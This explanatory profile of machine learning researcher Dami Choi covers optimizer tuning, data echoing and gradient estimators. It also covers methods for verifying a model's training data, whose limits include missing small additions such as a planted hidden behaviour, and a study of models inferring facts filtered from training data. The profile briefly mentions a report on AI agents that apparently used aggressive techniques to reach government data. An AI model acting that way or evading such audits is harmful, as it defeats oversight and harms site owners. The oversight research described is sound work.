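# Dami Choi: from machine learning research at the University of Toronto to Transluce

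## Who is Dami Choi, and what path led to Transluce?

Dami Choi is a machine learning researcher who studies how neural networks learn and, more recently, how trained networks work internally. Choi's early papers, written at the University of Toronto and Google Brain, then one of Google's main AI research teams, were about the mechanics of training. Since August 2024 Choi has worked at Transluce, a nonprofit lab that builds tools for examining AI systems. The best-known result of Choi's work there is a set of plain-English descriptions of every neuron in one of Meta's language models.

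The dates below come from Choi's own CV, in a copy from May 2025.

| Dates | Position | Place |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2018 | BASc in Engineering Science, majoring in electrical and computer engineering | University of Toronto |
| June 2018 – June 2019 | AI Resident | Google Brain |
| 2019 – | PhD student in computer science, advised by Chris J. Maddison and David Duvenaud | University of Toronto |
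| September 2022 – February 2023 | Student researcher, Translate team | Google Research |
| January – June 2024 | Astra Fellow | Constellation |
| August 2024 – | Member of technical staff | Transluce |

### Training, gradients, neurons and activations

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. These probabilities are useless at first because the network's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, start as random values. Training changes the weights a little at a time to improve the output. This requires a measure of how wrong the network is, called the loss. The usual loss for a language model is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is about 0.7 if that probability was one half, and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred.

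The gradient is a list of numbers, one per weight, each giving how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. To bring the loss down, one steps the other way:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

Consider a toy network with a single weight *w* that multiplies its input, where the input is 2 and the right answer is 6. With *w* = 1, the network outputs 2. If the loss is the squared error, (2*w* − 6)², the loss is 16 and the gradient is 4(2*w* − 6) = −16. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step changes the weight to 2.6, the output to 5.2, and the loss to 0.64. A few more steps bring *w* close to 3.

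Real models are trained the same way, but with billions of weights. The learning rate is a hyperparameter, a setting that people choose before training. The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, and many optimizers are more sophisticated than the subtraction above. Sometimes researchers can't compute the gradient exactly, for instance when one of the network's steps is random, so they approximate it from random samples with a formula called a gradient estimator.

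The network runs its calculation through a stack of layers, and a neuron is one hidden unit in a layer. In its simplest form, a neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. The result is a single number for each token of text, called the neuron's activation. Researchers also use "activation" for the whole list of numbers that a layer produces. Activations change with every input, while weights are fixed once training ends, so people look at activations to learn what a model is doing with a particular sentence.

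In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) worked with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with about eight billion weights. The model represents each token at a given layer as a list of 4,096 numbers, so a thousand tokens of text produce about four million numbers at one layer alone. The founders of Transluce, in the letter that launched the lab, called neuron activations "megabytes of arbitrary floating-point numbers".

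One reader who commented on that letter had asked Llama how many r's there are in "berry", and Llama answered zero. Transluce's viewing tool showed that groups of neurons related to currency and Indian cities were active, presumably because "Rs" is also the abbreviation for rupees. When the reader suppressed those neurons and asked again, Llama correctly answered two. This is only an anecdote, but it shows why someone might want a description of each neuron.

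### Toronto and Google

Choi did research with David Duvenaud before becoming Duvenaud's doctoral student. Their first joint paper, *Backpropagation through the Void*, written with Will Grathwohl, Yuhuai Wu and Geoff Roeder, concerns gradient estimators. It appeared at a conference in 2018, the year Choi finished the bachelor's degree and a year before the doctorate began. From May to August 2017, Choi held an Undergraduate Student Research Award from NSERC, Canada's federal funding council for science and engineering. These awards pay undergraduates to spend a term on research. The timing fits work on this paper, but the CV does not link the award to a particular project.

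In March 2018 Choi gave a talk on the same paper at the Vector Institute, an AI research institute in Toronto. Choi's CV lists no post or award there, only the talk. Choi could still have had a looser affiliation through a supervisor, which students sometimes list on papers but not necessarily on a CV, so the safe description of Choi's affiliation is "University of Toronto".

Choi then spent a year at Google Brain as an AI resident, a fixed-term research position for people early in their careers, and worked on two projects there. One, on "data echoing", was about speeding up training when loading and preparing examples is slower than the network's processing of them. The other compared optimizers. George Dahl and Christopher Shallue were co-authors on both, with Alexandre Passos joining the first and Zachary Nado, Jaehoon Lee and Chris Maddison the second. Maddison became one of Choi's two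 doctoral supervisors the same year. A paper on random search, with Niru Maheswaranathan, Luke Metz, George Tucker and Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, also dates from this period.

Back in Toronto, Choi's work at first stayed close to the supervisors' interests. Two papers came out in 2020. Choi co-wrote one, about gradient estimation, with Max Paulus, Daniel Tarlow, Andreas Krause and Maddison, and NeurIPS chose it for an oral presentation. The other, a workshop paper about optimizers that tune themselves, was co-written with Ricky Chen, Lukas Balles, Philipp Hennig and Duvenaud. NeurIPS also named Choi among its top 10% of reviewers that year. Neither the CV nor the publications page on Choi's university website has anything dated 2021 or 2022. In September 2022, Choi began working with the Translate team at Google, studying how a single model learns several tasks when some have far more data than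 others. Choi co-wrote the resulting paper with Behrooz Ghorbani, Orhan Firat, Justin Gilmer and five others.

### The fellowships, and the way into safety research

Choi held an NSERC CGS D, a competitive federal scholarship for doctoral students, from 2020 to 2023. The Open Phil AI Fellowship also supported the doctorate and is more relevant to Choi's later career.

In 2020, Choi was one of ten PhD fellows chosen from more than 380 applicants by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation whose focus areas include risks from advanced AI. It set aside about $2.3 million for the ten over five years, or roughly $230,000 each. The organisation looked for technical ability and an interest in making the long-term effects of AI a central concern of the applicant's research, but fellows could then choose what to work on. In the short biography on the announcement, Choi's stated interest was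 making the training of networks "faster, more reliable, and more interpretable" through inductive bias, meaning the assumptions built into a model or its training method. The Google papers fit the aims of speed and reliability. Almost none of Choi's work published by then concerned interpretability, though much of the work published since 2024 does.

Choi's move from optimization research to AI safety was more gradual than the usual outline, which dates it to 2024. A funder concerned with safety was already supporting Choi in 2020. By 2023 Choi was writing with Duvenaud and Yonadav Shavit on how a developer could prove what data a model had learned from, and in August of that year presented the work at the AI Safety Hub in Edinburgh. Choi then joined the Astra Fellowship at Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, California. The fellowship brings people into AI safety research and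 pairs them with experienced advisers. In June 2024, its last month, Choi and others released a paper on whether language models can piece together facts that are only hinted at across their training data. The co-authors included Johannes Treutlein, Jan Betley, Samuel Marks, Cem Anil, Roger Grosse and Owain Evans, and almost none of the group had written with Choi before. Choi also continued to work with earlier collaborators, and a paper on numerical prediction with language models, written with James Requeima, John Bronskill, Richard Turner and Duvenaud, came out in May 2024.

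The CV and the fellowship biography don't show how Choi then came to Transluce. Two other members of the 2020 fellowship class, Dan Hendrycks and Frances Ding, were students of Jacob Steinhardt, who later co-founded the lab, but that connection may mean little in a field this small.

### What Transluce is

Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann founded Transluce and run it as chief executive and chief scientist, respectively. Steinhardt is an associate professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and a former research scientist at OpenAI, according to SCAI's conference profile, *Jacob STEINHARDT*. Schwettmann is a research scientist at MIT, according to MIT News' *In the Media*, which cites a *Wired* article about work on the unexplained behaviour of AI agents.

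Choi was one of the lab's early staff, having started about two months before the founders' launch letter appeared on 23 October 2024. That same day, Choi, Huang, Kevin Meng, Daniel Johnson, Steinhardt and Schwettmann published *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* and released the neuron descriptions mentioned above.

The letter's argument is that companies should not be the main judges of whether their own AI is safe, because they have a commercial interest in the answer. Outsiders therefore need tools good enough to check, and since modern models produce far more data than people can read, the tools must themselves use AI. Two years on, the lab has three lines of work, which Transluce's *Research* page sets out:

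- incident investigations, such as a September 2026 report on AI agents that appear to have used aggressive techniques to get at public data on US and Canadian government websites;
- evaluations of model behaviour, including one on mental health that it announced in August 2026;
- training what it calls "Oversight Foundation Models", specialised models whose job is to test other models and answer questions about their behaviour.

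Transluce also makes Docent, a program for analysing long transcripts of what AI agents did. It said on a fundraising page from around December 2025 that more than 25 organisations were using Docent, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

The lab also works on rules for outside testing. It founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent testers. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, the forum issued a standard for such evaluations in December 2025 and an open letter in September 2026 asking all frontier AI companies to let evaluators work inside them. OpenAI agreed to a trial in November. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, a few of the lab's staff were to spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December 2026, reviewing how well the company's internal tests catch deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI pays for computing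 but not for the assessment. It must approve the staff and may ask for redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI has kept internal. The unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The announcement does not name the staff, so it is unknown whether Choi is one of them.

### Who pays for it

Transluce is a US tax-exempt charity, or 501(c)(3). In late 2025, its fundraising target for the year was $11 million, and it earned about 20% of its funding itself. The rest comes from donors, many of whom work for companies whose models the lab examines. Transluce discloses in its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, last updated on 3 November 2026, that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. It took no money from AI developers as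 organisations, and as of that update it had done no paid evaluations.

Thirty-eight percent is a lot for a lab that promotes itself as independent. The lab has some real protections. The donations were unrestricted, it refuses money that would give a funder editorial control, and anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer must stay out of evaluations of that developer's systems. But losing more than a third of its income would hurt the lab, and it knows this without being threatened. The figure may also understate the connection, because the policy counts only people who worked for a developer when they donated. Someone who left Anthropic in the spring and donated in the summer would not be counted in the 32%. Still, few nonprofits in the field publish such a figure, and the issue could not be debated without it.

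### Degree and present role

Choi's May 2025 CV still lists the doctorate as "2019 – Present". A web search finds no thesis by Choi, but this is weak evidence about whether the degree is finished, since universities can be slow to post theses and students can delay their release. It is therefore unclear whether Choi has finished, left or paused the degree.

The December 2025 paper by Huang and colleagues lists Choi as second author, under Transluce's name, with the first name printed as "Damie". In July 2026, Hugging Face's *Transluce* page, the lab's account on a site for sharing AI models, still showed Choi as a member. Choi was therefore probably working there in mid-2026, though people can stay listed on an online account after leaving a job. The lab's list of research from 2026 gives titles and dates but no authors, so it doesn't show which of the newer projects, if any, Choi worked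 on.

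## What did Choi's early research show about training neural networks?

Choi's early paper that matters most today is a 2019 comparison of optimizers. Its main finding was about how researchers run such comparisons.

### When one optimizer contains another

The simplest optimizer is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). It applies the subtraction rule from the previous section, computing the gradient on a small random batch of examples at each step. SGD with momentum keeps a running total of past gradients, giving older ones less weight, and steps along that total.

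Adam, the default choice for most of the past decade, also adjusts the step for each weight separately. It keeps two running averages per weight, *m* for the gradient and *v* for the squared gradient, and then computes:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × *m* / (√*v* + ε)

A weight whose gradients are usually large has a large √*v*, so Adam scales its steps down. The constant ε prevents division by zero, and most people leave it at its usual value of 0.00000001.

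Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019), in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, tuned Adam's ε like any other hyperparameter. If two weights have the same *m*, but √*v* is 0.01 for one and 0.1 for the other, then with ε near zero Adam divides *m* by about 0.01 and 0.1, which makes the first weight's step ten times larger. With ε = 10, it divides *m* by 10.01 and 10.1, so the steps differ by only about 1%. Both steps are also much smaller, but a higher learning rate makes up for that. With almost no per-weight adjustment left, Adam then behaves much like momentum.

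Raising ε and the learning rate together can therefore bring Adam's updates as close to momentum's as one likes. Momentum without its memory of past gradients is plain SGD. The paper calls optimizer A a special case of optimizer B if, for every setting of A's hyperparameters, some sequence of settings for B produces updates that get arbitrarily close to A's, whatever the gradients so far. By this definition, momentum is also a special case of RMSProp, a relative of Adam. Nesterov momentum, which looks slightly ahead before each step, is a special case of NAdam, which adds the same look-ahead to Adam.

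A well-tuned general optimizer should therefore never do worse than its special cases. Tuning Adam can closely match any result from tuning momentum, and having more options to choose from can't make the best one worse. If a study finds that Adam does worse than momentum, the researchers didn't find the right settings for Adam.

This is guaranteed only with unlimited tuning. Adam has more hyperparameters than momentum, so twenty random trials cover its possible settings less thoroughly, and momentum might do better when only twenty are run. The practical question is whether the argument still holds with the number of trials people can realistically run.

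### What the 2019 experiments found

The main experiments compared six optimizers (SGD, momentum, Nesterov momentum, RMSProp, Adam and NAdam) on four workloads, each pairing a network with a dataset. Three involved image classification: a small convolutional network on Fashion MNIST, ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The fourth trained a Transformer language model on LM1B, a collection of news text. A random search of tens to hundreds of trials tuned each optimizer separately on each workload, covering all of its hyperparameters and the schedule for lowering the learning rate. Batch size and the number of training steps stayed fixed within each workload.

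No general optimizer did worse than its special cases, within the error bars, on either final error or training speed. The choice of optimizer hardly mattered on ResNet-32, but on the Transformer, Adam took only about 60% as many steps as momentum to reach the target error. The best values of ε spanned ten orders of magnitude across the four workloads. On ResNet-50, NAdam reached 77.1% accuracy with ε = 9,475, a value few people would have thought to try.

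Choi, Shallue and colleagues then reran parts of two earlier studies that had reached different conclusions from their own. In 2017, Ashia Wilson and colleagues reported that adaptive methods such as Adam gave worse test results than SGD. In 2019, Frank Schneider and colleagues published a benchmark in which Adam sometimes lost to simpler methods. Choi's team reproduced both sets of rankings using the original, narrow hyperparameter searches, but the rankings changed when they widened the searches.

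| Workload | Tuning only the learning rate | Tuning the other hyperparameters too |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 (Wilson and colleagues) | Adam and RMSProp behind SGD and momentum | All four nearly equal |
| Convolutional network on CIFAR-100 (Schneider and colleagues) | Adam behind momentum | Adam first, then momentum, then SGD |
| LSTM language model on *War and Peace* (Schneider and colleagues) | SGD slightly ahead of the other two | Adam first, then momentum, then SGD |

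These reruns are more convincing than the main experiments because almost nothing changed except the search. In the main experiments, the researchers chose the search ranges after preliminary runs, so the results depend partly on their skill at tuning. They acknowledged this and warned that the details might not carry over to other workloads or tuning methods. They also didn't vary the batch size, though they suspected that the inclusion argument would hold at any size.

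### How the warning has held up

In *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, Dahl and colleagues (2023) argued that progress on training methods had stalled for lack of a convincing way to compare them. They introduced AlgoPerf, a benchmark that measures how long a training method takes to reach a set level of performance on fixed hardware. George Dahl and Zachary Nado, two of Choi's co-authors on the 2019 paper, worked on it with Frank Schneider, whose rankings that paper had overturned. Their collaboration suggests that people on both sides of the disagreement came to accept that tuning needs rules, but AlgoPerf isn't independent support for the warning because Choi's co-authors helped create it.

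Under AlgoPerf's main rules, entrants must submit an optimizer and the ranges of settings to search, and the same ranges apply to every workload. The organisers draw five settings at random from those ranges and count the fastest successful run. They repeat this five times and take the median. A second track allows no outside tuning. Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Neural Network Training*, reported on the first competition, which drew 18 entries from 10 teams. An entry using Shampoo won the main track, training about 28% faster on average than a tuned Adam-type baseline. Shampoo rescales a layer's gradients together as a matrix, whereas Adam rescales each weight's gradient separately. The entry was fastest on only two of the eight workloads, but won because it was reliable on most of them.

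The evidence on tuning is even clearer for language models. The usual baseline there is AdamW, a version of Adam with a separate term, called weight decay, that pulls weights towards zero. Many papers have claimed that a new optimizer trains up to twice as fast. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tuned eleven optimizers on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, and at 1.2 billion parameters the advantage was only about 1.1 times. When they changed only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe, a 100-million-parameter model trained up to twice as fast, so weak tuning of the baseline could account for an entire twofold speedup.

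Careful tuning hasn't produced agreement on the best optimizer, however. In the same month, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) published *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, a comparison for which they trained about 2,900 models. At 720 million parameters, they found that AdEMAMix and MARS, two methods closer to Adam, performed best, whereas Wen and colleagues had found that matrix-based optimizers such as Muon and SOAP did. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to batch size and some to tuning. *Clarifying Shampoo* (2026) attributes the two studies' mixed results for SOAP and Muon to numerical details, including the lack of careful ε tuning in both studies.

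The batch-size explanation now has direct support. In *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026) retuned five optimizers at every batch size. SOAP was best from 128,000 to 1 million tokens per batch but fell to third at 2 million, where Shampoo was best. Even a thorough search can therefore give a misleading ranking if it uses only one batch size. This doesn't refute the inclusion argument, which applies only when one optimizer can imitate another.

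The specific advice about ε has a more mixed record. *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (2025) reports that values from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹⁵ worked about equally well for a language model. But the test kept the other hyperparameters at their best values for ε = 10⁻⁸, so it could not find settings where a large ε needs a higher learning rate. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey, lists nine things to tune in a strong AdamW baseline, and ε isn't among them. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which is about tracing a model's outputs to its internal parts, does credit the 2019 advice with fixing a performance gap. Tuning ε and the learning rate together led to ε = 0.01, a million times the default.

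Some researchers lack the resources for this much tuning and use shortcuts. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) describes one, which carries a learning rate from one optimizer to another by matching the typical size of their updates. This is reasonable for the learning rate, but it doesn't set the other hyperparameters, which can also differ between optimizers. In Wen and colleagues' tests, for example, the best weight decay was about 0.6 for the optimizer Lion and 0.1 for AdamW.

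Researchers still disagree, but developers are already using Muon. DeepSeek released a model trained with it in 2026, according to the Simons Foundation's *How Flatiron Institute Mathematicians Helped Make AI More Efficient* (2026). Wen and colleagues had predicted from their smaller runs that Muon would perform slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. The released model can't settle whether they were right, because there is no equally well-tuned AdamW version to compare it with.

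The later studies support the warning that tuning can determine an optimizer's rank. The 2019 paper went further and suggested that the search space might be the single most important factor behind published rankings. That claim is harder to defend now, because batch size can reverse a ranking even after retuning.

### Data echoing

Choi's other main project at Google was about hardware that sits idle during training. Before a network can learn from an image, ordinary processors and disks have to read the file, decompress it, shuffle it among others, alter it at random (by cropping or flipping, say) and group it into a batch. The accelerator, a specialised chip such as a GPU, then computes the gradient and updates the weights. If preparing a batch takes two seconds and the update takes one, the accelerator is idle half the time, and a faster one wouldn't speed up training.

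Choi, Passos and colleagues (2019), in *Faster Neural Network Training with Data Echoing*, proposed using each piece of prepared data several times while the next is on its way. The number of uses is the echoing factor, *e*. When the two parts of the pipeline run in parallel, the time for one round of preparation and *e* updates is:

max(preparation time, *e* × update time)

In the example above, a factor of 2 gives two updates every two seconds instead of one. Repeated data is usually a little less useful than new data, so training time falls by less than half.

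One can repeat the data at different points in the pipeline:

- before the random alterations, so that each copy of an image looks slightly different;
- after the alterations but before batching, so that identical copies end up scattered across batches;
- after batching, so that the network sees the same whole batch again.

Repeating data earlier generally worked better, because the copies were more like new data. But repeating data saves only the work done before that point, so it has to happen after the slowest stage. If randomly altering the images is the slowest stage, for instance, repeating them before it won't help.

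The researchers tested this on five workloads covering image classification, object detection and language modelling. They tuned each variant separately, with 50 or 100 trials per search, and repeated every search five times. With a factor of 2, every variant needed less new data than ordinary training to reach the same performance, except repeating whole batches for ResNet-50, which made no difference. In a test where ImageNet files came over a network and preparation took about six times as long as an update, a factor of 5 made training 3.25 times faster.

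More repetition helps only up to a point. For a Transformer with batches of 1,024 examples, the best repetition factor was between 4 and 8. A factor of 16 needed more new data than the smaller factors did, but still less than no repetition. Larger batches allowed more repetition, and more shuffling helped, though it used more memory. The method doesn't help when the accelerator is already busy all the time.

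*Stochastic Optimization with Laggard Data Pipelines* (Agarwal, Anil and colleagues, 2020) gave the first mathematical analysis of how training with repeated batches converges. In their blog post *Speeding Up Neural Network Training with Data Echoing* (2020), Choi and Dahl expected such methods to become increasingly important as accelerators outpaced other hardware. AlgoPerf's rules list data echoing as a technique that entrants may use, but this is little evidence of how many people use it. It is probably less useful for large language models, where reading text takes little work compared with the calculation for each token.

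### Learning a less noisy gradient

Choi's first paper with Duvenaud was about gradient estimators. Suppose a network makes a random choice *b*, with probabilities that depend on its weights θ, and then receives a score *f*(*b*). One wants the gradient of the average score, but a choice between discrete options has no slope to follow, and *f* may be a black box. A standard gradient estimator, REINFORCE, needs only samples:

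estimate = *f*(*b*) × ∂ log *p*(*b*|θ) / ∂θ

The estimate is unbiased (correct on average), but it can be extremely noisy. In one test problem from the paper, *b* is 1 with probability θ and otherwise 0, and the score is (*b* − 0.499)². The true gradient is 0.002, but at θ = 0.5, REINFORCE gives about 0.502 when *b* is 1 and −0.498 when *b* is 0. Each sample is about 250 times too large in magnitude, and half have the wrong sign.

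Subtracting 0.25 from the score before multiplying changes the two estimates to 0.002002 and 0.001998. The average stays the same because the subtracted part cancels out over the two outcomes, but nearly all the noise is gone. A quantity used this way is called a control variate. A constant is enough here, but in harder problems the best quantity to subtract depends on *b*.

Grathwohl, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *Backpropagation through the Void*, trained a second neural network, *c*, to supply it. For continuous choices, their estimator is:

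estimate = [*f*(*b*) − *c*(*b*)] × ∂ log *p*(*b*|θ) / ∂θ + ∂*c*(*b*) / ∂θ

The last term requires writing *b* as a smooth function of θ and random noise, so that one can differentiate *c* through it. The estimator subtracts one estimate of the gradient of *c*'s average value and adds back another. The two cancel on average, so the estimator stays unbiased even if *c* approximates *f* poorly.

A good *c* makes the estimator less noisy, so the researchers train *c* alongside the main network to make the square of the estimate small. Since *c* can't change the estimate's average, a smaller average square means a smaller variance. For discrete choices, a second version called RELAX uses a continuous stand-in for *b* and a correction that keeps the estimate unbiased.

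In one experiment, a program learned to balance a pole on a moving cart in an average of 472 attempts with the new estimator, compared with 1,152 with advantage actor-critic, a standard method. This task is very easy, however, and the reinforcement learning results need some caution. George Tucker found a bug in the first code released for them, as the paper acknowledges. In 2018 he and colleagues argued in *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* that learned control variates of this general kind did not reduce noise on common test tasks compared with simpler ones, and that implementation details explained earlier gains. Their criticism casts doubt on how much the extra network helps in reinforcement learning, but it does not affect the proof that the estimator is unbiased.

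### Other papers from the period

Guided evolutionary strategies is a 2019 method for cases where only a rough or biased gradient is available. It searches at random but tries more steps in the directions given by that gradient, so it can use the gradient without depending on it entirely.

Methods already existed for replacing a random choice of one item from a list with a smooth approximation. The 2020 paper on stochastic softmax tricks extended the idea to structured choices, such as a subset of items or a tree connecting the points of a network.

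"Order Matters in the Presence of Dataset Imbalance for Multilingual Learning" (2023) came out of Choi's work with Google's Translate team. It showed that training first on languages with plenty of data, then on a mixture that includes languages with little, gave better results than using one fixed mixture throughout.

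## How did Choi's research turn to AI safety?

Choi moved into AI safety with two papers about training data. The first, from 2023, proposed a way to check what data a developer used to train a model. The second, from 2024, found that a model can work out facts that none of its training documents state, so even a complete and accurate list of the data may not reveal everything a model has learned.

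### Why anyone would want proof

Customers and regulators mostly have to take a developer's word for what went into a model. An auditor can test the finished model, but the tests may miss some of its abilities. Knowing how much data the developer used, and whether it included texts on hacking, for example, would help, but a developer who wanted to avoid scrutiny could lie about both.

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) called this problem "Proof-of-Training-Data". They wanted a procedure that an honest developer would almost always pass and a dishonest one would almost always fail. They also had agreements between countries in mind, and compared their method to inspections of nuclear launchers under New START. The method would let inspectors examine a model that the other side had declared, but would not help them find a secret one.

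Checking a training run by repeating all of it would take as much computing power as the original, so a government would need as much for audits as all the developers put together. The results also wouldn't match exactly, because small variations in the hardware's calculations change the final weights. The researchers therefore looked for tests that need less computing power. They started from "proof of learning", a 2021 method for settling who trained a model, in which the verifier repeats only short stretches of the run.

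### How the check works

The developer hands over the training data, the code, the hyperparameters and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at regular intervals. Developers already save checkpoints during large runs. The verifier then takes four steps:

1. Run the dataset through a hash function, which turns it into a short code that changes completely if the data changes at all. The developer must use this code to set the network's random starting weights and the order of the data, so the verifier can recompute both.
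2. Take a sample, such as 1%, of the data from each segment of training (the stretch between two checkpoints), and test whether the network really trained on it then.
3. Measure how far the weights moved in each segment, and flag any segment that stands out.
4. Retrain the flagged segments, and a few random ones, and compare the resulting weights with the developer's checkpoints.

The first step stops a developer from choosing starting weights or data to fit a model it already has. If the developer alters one character of the dataset, the required data order changes completely and the checkpoints no longer match.

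The second step relies on an effect that, as far as the researchers knew, nobody had documented. A network does slightly better on data it has just seen, and this advantage fades as training continues. They measured it as:

memorisation = average loss on held-out data − loss on this example

Suppose the average loss on held-out data, which the developer keeps out of training, is 3.00 at two neighbouring checkpoints, while the loss on one passage falls from 2.99 to 2.90. Memorisation of that passage, the gap between the two losses, has jumped from 0.01 to 0.10. On average, the largest jump comes at the checkpoint saved just after the network trained on the passage. If the developer made up a checkpoint, the jump won't be there.

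A single passage is weak evidence, so the verifier checks many. If the network had not trained on the listed data in that segment, about half of the sampled passages would show a jump larger than the median for the whole dataset. In a sample of 100 passages, 70 or more would show such a jump by chance only about once in 25,000 trials.

The verifier can also estimate how much of the listed data the developer skipped. By definition, 10% of held-out passages have jumps in the lowest tenth. Suppose only 1% of the passages that the network trained on have jumps that small. If the developer skipped half of the listed data, 5.5% of the listed passages would have jumps that small, halfway between 1% and 10%. Dividing 5.5% by 10% gives an upper limit of 55% for the skipped share, compared with the true value of 50%.

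### What the tests caught, and what they cost

The researchers trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, on about 8.8 billion tokens. They also used three Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters, whose makers publish the exact order of the training data. The memorisation effect was clearer in larger models and weaker near the end of training. In GPT-2, a 1% sample was enough to tell honest training from a run that skipped 5% of its listed data. The estimate of skipped data worked poorly on the smallest Pythia model.

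Hidden extra data is harder to catch, because the verifier can't test passages it has never seen. The memorisation test did not detect it in the GPT-2 experiments. But the weights moved unusually far in the affected segment, and retraining that segment gave a clearly different result. This revealed the extra data both when the researchers added 50% more from the same source and when they added only 5% from a different one.

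According to the paper, its new tests use 1.3% as much compute as the original training run. This figure covers four loss measurements on 1% samples, each using about a third as much compute as training on the same data, but it excludes retraining. The GPT-2 run had 18 segments, so retraining one would add about 5.6%, or four times the compute of the new tests. Saving checkpoints more often would reduce the compute needed to retrain each segment.

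Choi and colleagues called their tests an opening proposal and did not claim to have proved them secure. The method misses small additions to the training data, so it can't yet show whether a developer used a particular copyrighted text or planted a hidden behaviour. Verifiers need hardware that can reproduce parts of the training run, and they must see data, weights and code that companies usually keep secret. The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, because nobody knows in advance what data those attempts will produce. Reinforcement learning has since become a large part of how companies train their leading models, so this gap is more serious than it was in 2023.

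Chips that support "confidential computing" might eventually help, because they can prove which code they are running and that nobody has tampered with it. But according to *AViD Workshop 2026*, published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, current versions are typically unsuitable for large-scale training, require trust in the chip's maker and offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. Neither approach is therefore ready to verify the training of a frontier model.

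### The unnamed city

Suppose a verifier did have a complete list of the training data, and the developer had removed every document that states some dangerous fact, such as a step in making a biological weapon. Other documents could still contain hints that a model might combine.

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can do this with harmless facts. They used finetuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset. In Choi's experiment, they gave Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos code names such as "City 50337". The training examples contained only distances and compass directions between these places and known cities. One example put City 50337 about 11,800 km from Santiago.

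Each distance places the unknown city on a circle around a known one, and several circles narrow it down to one spot. The researchers made this harder by using only known cities at least 2,000 km away and adding random errors of up to 200 km to the distances. They also asked for each answer with no distances in the prompt and no written reasoning first.

After training on about 25,000 examples, GPT-3.5 named the right city 56% of the time on average. It could also use what it had learned to choose a common food in the city from five options. The wrong options came from neighbouring countries, and it gave the right answer an average probability of 57%, compared with 20% for random guessing. GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5 on questions about the cities.

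These results come from favourable examples. The researchers chose famous cities because models already tend to name them. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 answered Istanbul, even when it had distances to nearby Turkish cities. The models could tell London from Paris but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city.

### Other tasks and failures

The other four tasks used hidden facts of different kinds.

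| Task | What the training examples showed | What the models could do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | Single flips of four coins, two of them biased | GPT-3.5 could tell which way a coin leaned, but not whether it was biased or fair; GPT-4 did well on both |
| Functions | Inputs and outputs of 19 simple functions, such as *x* + 14 | GPT-3.5 could define most of the simplest ones in code, but struggled with ones like 3*x* + 2 |
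| Mixture of functions | Inputs and outputs from two functions with no names | Both models picked out the right pair more often than the baseline, but GPT-3.5 still did poorly |
| Parity | Whether sums of hidden 0s and 1s were odd or even | GPT-3.5 gave the right value of each hidden digit an average probability of 80%, where guessing gives 50% |

The failures were hard to predict. GPT-3.5 defined *x* − 1 correctly about 65% of the time but almost never did so for *x* + 5, often answering *x* + 2 or *x* + 3 instead. A model could also learn the training examples without being able to describe the pattern behind them. In the mixture task, GPT-3.5 learned the examples almost perfectly but still had trouble identifying the functions.

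For comparison, the researchers tested in-context learning by putting up to 200 of the training examples in a prompt and asking an ordinary GPT-3.5 the same questions. It did no better than the baseline on cities, coins and parity. It beat the baseline on both function tasks, but finetuning worked better overall.

The comparison favored finetuning, which used far more examples, up to 32,000 relevant to a single question. The model in the prompt test also could not write out its reasoning, and the researchers had picked tasks to suit finetuning. Still, going from 10 to 200 examples in the prompt made little difference, so the shortage of examples may not explain much of the gap. The comparison is most useful as evidence that the finetuned models worked out the hidden facts during training, rather than just recalling examples and solving the problem when asked.

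GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both models, which suggests that larger models are better at this. But when the researchers repeated the parity task with Llama 3, the 8-billion-parameter model was better at stating the hidden values than the 70-billion-parameter model.

### What this means for filtering data

Removing a dangerous fact from the training data may not keep a model from learning it. But the researchers thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to learn removed facts that matter for safety. The researchers' datasets contained thousands of examples about the same few hidden facts, whereas real hints would be scattered among huge numbers of irrelevant documents.

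Some readers doubted that this was "reasoning". A model already has a concept of Paris, and finetuning may only attach a new name to it. That explanation is plausible for the city task but fits the mixture task less well, since those functions had no names. The danger doesn't depend on whether this counts as reasoning, because a model that attached a code name to a known toxin would still have learned something that the filter was supposed to hide.

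In later experiments, models failed to combine two invented facts without writing out their reasoning, but could succeed when one was invented and the other came from ordinary text. This fits the food questions, where the city's identity was new to the model but facts about French food were not. It suggests that a dangerous inference requiring several newly learned facts might be much harder.

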